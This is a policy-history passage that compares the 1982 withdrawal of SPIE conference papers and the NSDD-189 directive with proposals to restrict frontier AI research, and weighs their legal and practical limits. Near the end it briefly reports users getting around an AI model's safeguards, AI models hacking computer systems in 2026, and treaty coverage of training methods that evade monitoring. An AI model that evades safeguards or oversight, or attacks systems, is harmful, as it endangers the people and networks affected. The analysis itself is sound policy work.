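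The policy was that the results of research meeting the definition should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security required control over federally funded work at colleges, universities and laboratories, the government was to control it by classifying it. The funding agency had to decide whether classification was appropriate before making an award, and then review its awards periodically. It could not restrict the conduct or reporting of unclassified work, "except as provided in applicable U.S. statutes".

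Without that last clause, the directive would have been more protective than the Corson report, because it left no gray area between open and classified work. Critics called the clause a loophole. A covering memorandum from Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser, stressed that agencies could still use their statutory powers to control unclassified information. Goodwin (1987) pointed out in *Making waves* that McFarlane was reminding officials and researchers of this in case they had missed it. The Pentagon had defended most of the San Diego withdrawals under ITAR, which rested on the Arms Export Control Act, and an official could argue that the Act was one of the applicable statutes.

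NSDD-189 would thus have helped Sakai but might not have saved his talk, and it did not formally cover industrial contract work. The department's rules for implementing it were more useful to industry. By 1986, according to *Controls on Sensitive Research*, the department left unclassified basic research open in both universities and industry. It might still control exploratory development, the next stage towards a product, but only if the contract had given notice. The Air Force promised not to add restrictions afterwards. If the department had followed such a rule in 1982, it could have stopped far fewer talks at the last minute, though it might have written more restrictions into contracts.

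The San Diego meeting probably helped put conferences on the White House agenda. In December 1982 Reagan ordered a study of, among other things, what the policy should be on information presented at open scientific meetings. An interagency group wrote seven drafts without reaching full agreement and disbanded in February 1983, and a wider study replaced it. Goodwin describes NSDD-189 as an attempt to calm the anger over the exclusion of papers from conferences, and San Diego was by far the largest known case.

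The Corson panel's work predated the withdrawals, and the background section of *NSDD 189* cited the panel's study. Three years and several more disputes, including one at SPIE's 1985 meeting, separated the withdrawals from the directive. The San Diego withdrawals were probably one cause of the directive among several, and there is no direct evidence that they were necessary for it.

### The directive since 1985

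The 1985 directive did not fully settle the dispute. In October 1986 John Poindexter, McFarlane's successor, issued a policy calling for new controls on "sensitive" unclassified information in computer systems. The policy defined "sensitive" broadly enough to cover economic and agricultural data. After the attacks of September 2001, universities again reported more limits on publishing and on foreign researchers.

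The Defense Department reaffirmed the directive in June 2008. The Federation of American Scientists reported in *DoD Renounces Security Restrictions on Unclassified Research* that Under Secretary John Young had told the services not to restrict the results of contracted fundamental research unless the work was classified or a "statute, regulation, or Executive Order" required it. His exception was wider than Reagan's, which had mentioned only statutes. But Young also wrote that the department should not manage fundamental research in ways that made it subject to limits on foreign researchers.

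NSDD-189 was still in force in March 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* (2026). The EAR now exempt technology that arises from fundamental research and is intended for publication, unless the researchers have accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. The Corson panel preferred to handle gray areas by writing such restrictions into contracts, but a university that agrees to them can lose its exemption.

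Recent pressure has mostly concerned China, and who takes part in research more than what they publish. Over the year to March 2026, the National Science Foundation restricted awards to people and institutions associated with "malign" foreign talent recruitment programmes, and the Defense Department announced stronger security measures for fundamental research. A bill introduced in both houses of Congress in September 2025 would deny universities federal money for fundamental research in collaboration with listed foreign entities and with any Chinese university that supports national defence work. Mayer Brown still described it as a draft in March 2026. Another proposal would have made universities track some Pentagon-funded researchers after they left and report any later work for designated foreign entities, but Congress left it out of the 2026 defence authorization act. None of these measures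 would repeal the rule that unclassified fundamental research may be published, but several conflict with Young's instruction about foreign researchers.

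## The case as a precedent for restricting AI research

The Pentagon treated artificial intelligence as sensitive at the time of the San Diego dispute. A list of highly sensitive defence technologies that accompanied *Stifling scientific communications to protect US technology* in June 1983 included AI for codebreaking, aircraft command, target planning and photo interpretation. These were specific military uses, whereas recent proposals would restrict research on general-purpose AI, mostly because their authors fear what the resulting systems could do.

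### What the proposals would restrict

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, contains a draft treaty that would ban some AI research. The treaty is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until developers can do it safely. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned the largest training runs and monitored AI chips.

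Better algorithms could undo those limits, because they get more capability out of the same computation. Article VIII of the draft therefore covers research on better AI chips, on training methods that could evade monitoring, and on training methods that would greatly improve general-purpose AI or greatly reduce the computation it needs. An international body would decide which of this research to prohibit and which to allow under monitoring. Countries could not fund, teach or publish the prohibited work. Research on specific applications such as medical diagnosis would remain unrestricted.

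As precedents for Article VIII, Scher and colleagues list:

- the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons "born secret", meaning secret from the moment anyone produces it
- ITAR, and the rule that sharing controlled technology with a foreigner counts as an export
- the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which lets the government forbid inventors to disclose their inventions
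- the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed to voluntary guidelines that ruled out some dangerous experiments

The San Diego withdrawals are not on the list, and no published AI proposal seems to rely on them. So neither supporters nor opponents of restriction appear to have made the comparison below in print.

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines how the United States could classify AI research under its own law. The scheme follows the model of the Atomic Energy Act, so agencies could classify even privately funded results. Mark and Scher use it as an example for legal analysis and do not argue that it should take priority over other policies.

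*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) describes 28 ways to check compliance with a research ban, including prepublication review. Unlike the cryptographers' scheme of 1981, which was voluntary, this review would require organisations and researchers doing high-risk work to submit their results before publishing them. Reviewers, perhaps with automated help, would check for prohibited research.

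Many computer scientists oppose such restrictions. In *Reclaiming the Future*, a paper for the Computing Research Association, Aiken, Jensen and colleagues (2025) asked Congress and the president to reaffirm NSDD-189. They opposed any new "sensitive but not classified" label and credited the American position in AI to research investments of the 1980s and 1990s.

### Two arguments from San Diego

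A supporter of restriction could argue from the case like this:

1. The San Diego papers were unclassified, and the government had neither a court order nor a new law against them.
2. Officials still got about 150 of them withdrawn at short notice, because the authors depended on defence money and feared export penalties.
3. AI researchers also depend on the government in some ways and fear penalties.
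4. The government could therefore hold back AI papers quickly with the powers it already has.

The record supports the first two steps. However, Corson expected many of the papers to appear in the proceedings, so the case is evidence that officials can delay a result, but it provides little evidence about whether they can keep it from a determined rival for years. The third step is the weakest, because the government has much less control over most AI laboratories than it had over the SPIE authors.

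An opponent could draw the contrary lesson:

1. Nobody had judged any of the withdrawn papers sensitive enough to classify, and officials and organisers gave differing reasons for the withdrawals.
2. The choice of papers was therefore arbitrary.
3. Scientists resisted this and similar restrictions, and their resistance helped to produce NSDD-189.
4. Officials reviewing AI papers would work under similar pressures, so their choices would also be arbitrary and would provoke a similar backlash.

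The evidence does not fully support the second step. The only withdrawn paper whose content is public, on deformable mirrors, had a plausible military use. The reviewers also had little time. A review with published criteria and a reasonable deadline might be less arbitrary.

The San Diego meeting was only one cause of the backlash. Ackland and Atlas reported that major universities had declined to join the Pentagon's VHSIC chip programme because of its limits on publication and foreign researchers, a dispute that began well before the meeting. The backlash did not stop the Pentagon from restricting about 30 papers at another SPIE meeting in 1985. Researchers protesting against AI restrictions might also get less public sympathy, since many people distrust AI.

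### How AI research differs

Both arguments depend on AI research resembling the optics research of 1982. The SPIE authors' defence contracts gave officials a reason to review the papers and gave the authors a reason to obey. Even with these contracts, control depended on researchers' cooperation. In April 1983 a forum of university presidents and defence officials approved a report stating that contract controls rested on the "presumed willingness" of researchers to protect truly sensitive information.

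The companies that build the most capable AI models mostly pay for their own research. They have made no such promise about it, and the government cannot classify most of it under the ordinary rules. Mark and Scher conclude that Congress would have to pass a new law before agencies could run a scheme like theirs. Officials might act quickly once they had that law, but the San Diego case is no evidence of how long it would take to pass. University researchers with federal grants are in a position closer to that of the SPIE authors, though NSDD-189 now gives their unclassified results some protection.

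Officials would also find it harder to intervene in time. SPIE's programme gave them a list of speakers, a date and an organiser to warn. An AI researcher can post a paper online as soon as it is finished, and after that the government can do little. In a 1984 memorandum to the State Department, *Revised Proposed International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR)*, the Justice Department warned that it could not "conceive of circumstances" in which the government could constitutionally restrict the export of information already in the public domain.

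Reviewers would therefore need to learn of the work before it was finished. Scher suggests that high-risk organisations register their research plans in advance, but this would not catch people who hide their work. He cites Peter Barnett's finding that developers needed fewer than eight H100s (Nvidia AI chips), or the equivalent, for about half of the algorithmic innovations in the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Eight H100s would cost about $250,000 at the 2025 prices that Scher and colleagues give. Their draft treaty would let people keep up to 16 outside monitored facilities, so chip inspections alone would miss a lot of this research.

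However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in larger training runs, and testing them at that scale requires more chips and is easier to detect. Scher guesses that making frontier AI research illegal would cut total effort to between 1 and 10 percent of its previous level, a figure he calls speculative.

The restrictions also differ in purpose. At San Diego the Defense Department wanted to keep information from the Soviet bloc while the United States went on using it. Mark and Scher's scheme partly shares this purpose, since they think classification could keep valuable methods from rival countries as well as malicious groups. But the draft treaty would slow everyone down, including the United States.

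That weakens some of the old objections to secrecy. The Corson panel wanted the United States to stay ahead by using new results faster than its rivals. This doesn't help someone who thinks the results are dangerous in anybody's hands. The Los Angeles Times quoted Edward Teller's complaint that secrecy "hurts our opponents a little and us a great deal". His objection, though strong for a country trying to win a race, is weaker for countries that have agreed to slow down together.

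Slowing AI research worldwide would require cooperation from almost every country with the relevant expertise. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. In San Diego in 1982, one government restricted work it had paid for, which is much easier than enforcing a ban jointly with a rival.

AI companies also withhold many of their methods for commercial reasons. Scher expects that if the leading groups neither published nor leaked their methods, outsiders would be limited to what the open-source community knew, perhaps several months behind the frontier. A publication ban would then mainly affect universities and developers who share their work. It would do little to prevent theft or to stop employees from taking what they know to a new job. Scher notes that algorithmic secrets are often small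 pieces of knowledge that are hard to secure. NSDD-189 doesn't protect such secrets from government control, because its definition of fundamental research covers only results that researchers ordinarily publish.

### A cheaper training method under the Corson criteria

Suppose a university group working under a federal contract finds a way to train general-purpose models with a tenth of the usual computation. Under the Corson panel's scheme, four criteria would determine whether the government could restrict the group's unclassified paper.

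The field is advancing fast and companies could adopt the method within months, so the method meets the criterion about speed. It probably also meets the criterion about military use, because general-purpose models have both civilian and military applications and a training method is a production process.

It is harder to judge whether the paper would give a rival a significant near-term military advantage. A country short of chips could use the paper's method to train a model with a tenth of the computation otherwise needed. But it would still need data, engineers and a military use for the model, and the method might not work in very large training runs.

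The remaining criterion is that the United States is the only source, perhaps along with friendly countries whose controls are equally secure. The paper probably fails it, because Chinese companies are working on the same problem. If half of the innovations in two leading models needed so few chips, another group could well find this one too. The panel would probably have left the paper unrestricted. Even if the paper had met all four criteria, the funding agency could only have asked for changes.

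Article VIII of the draft treaty would probably bar the group from publishing the method or even continuing the research, because it covers methods that "dramatically reduce the computational resources" needed for superintelligence. The treaty bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a measure of the total number of calculations. With the new method, a run at that limit could produce a model that would previously have taken 10^25 FLOP. The restriction would apply even though Chinese researchers might find the method themselves, since China would have to ban it as well.

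The two results differ because the Corson criteria test whether secrecy would preserve an American lead. A government trying to stay ahead of China could adapt them to AI, but one trying to stop superintelligence would need different criteria, such as how much a paper would reduce the computation needed for training and whether inspectors could still detect that training.

### The constitutional question

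No court ruled on whether the San Diego withdrawals were an unlawful prior restraint, but government lawyers had already questioned the rules behind them.

In 1978 the Justice Department told Frank Press, President Carter's science adviser, that ITAR's licensing rules were presumptively unconstitutional because they covered so much protected speech. It thought the government might overcome this problem for cryptography if it set more precise standards for refusing a licence and sought prompt court review whenever it barred someone from communicating.

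The State Department instead tried to narrow the rules. Its 1984 draft let companies and universities share unclassified technical data with many of their full-time foreign employees, but a scientist would have needed written permission to share such data with a foreign student, friend or conference visitor. The Justice Department still thought this raised serious constitutional questions.

Justice Department lawyers accepted that a "grave and immediate threat to national security" might justify a prior restraint. In their 1981 opinion on the EAR, they also wrote that rules punishing disclosure afterwards could cover far more conduct than a licensing scheme. Congress might therefore have a better chance of making it a crime to publish certain AI methods than of requiring permission to publish them. The threat of prison would deter some authors, but any punishment would come after other people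 had copied the paper.

After lawyers raised free-speech objections, the Pentagon also began stamping some papers with a notice about the penalties for releasing them to foreigners without a licence. The notice was less than a formal ban, but fear of those penalties had been enough to make one engineer withdraw at San Diego.

The nearest thing to a court test of the San Diego restrictions was Daniel Bernstein's challenge to ITAR's licensing rules in the 1990s. Bernstein had developed an encryption algorithm called Snuffle as an academic project, and he argued that the rules stopped him from teaching it, presenting it at conferences or publishing it. A federal district court sided with him in 1996. According to Mark and Scher, a federal appeals court later protected Snuffle because Bernstein had used it to communicate with other people, but did not extend the protection to object code, which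 only machines read. The case never reached the Supreme Court and is not binding precedent.

Mark and Scher infer that the First Amendment probably protects AI research papers and the training algorithms that engineers write and discuss, but probably not a model's weights, the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves. To stop a paper, the government would have to show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage, the standard from the 1971 Pentagon Papers case.

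The government has met that standard at least once, in 1979, when a federal district court barred the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how to build a hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published a letter on the subject, so no higher court decided whether the ban was lawful.

The cheaper training method would be a harder case for the government. Any damage would come only after somebody had read the paper, used the method to build a dangerous model, and then misused the model or lost control of it, so it would be difficult to describe the damage as immediate. Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that AI had not yet demonstrated its destructive potential as nuclear weapons had. The government now has more evidence of that potential, including several incidents in 2026 in which AI models hacked computer systems, but it would still have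 to connect the expected damage to the particular paper.

### Models and papers

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It was the first time the government had used export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier AI models. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, officials cited reports that users could get around Fable's safeguards and use it to create cybersecurity threats. The government moved even faster than it had with the San Diego papers, giving Anthropic 90 minutes to comply.

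The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. On 26 June the government let a small group of vetted users return to Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic had agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic did not challenge the controls in court, but Legion, a legal technology company whose Canadian staff had lost access, sued the government.

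As at San Diego, a restriction aimed at foreigners also shut out Americans, and those affected complied before a court had examined its legal basis. Unlike the SPIE authors, Anthropic did not rely on a defence contract to fund the work. The episode therefore supports the claim that the government can pressure a private AI company at short notice.

The order is much weaker evidence that the government could stop Anthropic's researchers from publishing. It restricted the use of a service, which Anthropic could switch off and later restore, whereas nobody can recall a paper once others have copied it. If Mark and Scher are right about weights, the government also has a stronger constitutional case for controlling models than for controlling papers.

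The controls may have influenced other companies. On 26 June OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the administration approved a broad launch in July. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary review of new models and expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the liberal think tank Center for American Progress, argued that the threat of export controls had made the review voluntary in name only, with no statute or public rules behind it.

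The think tank accepted that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that a president may sometimes need to restrict a model temporarily. It wanted Congress to require clear procedures, public disclosure and access to the courts. The Justice Department had recommended similar safeguards for cryptography in 1978, four years before the San Diego meeting.
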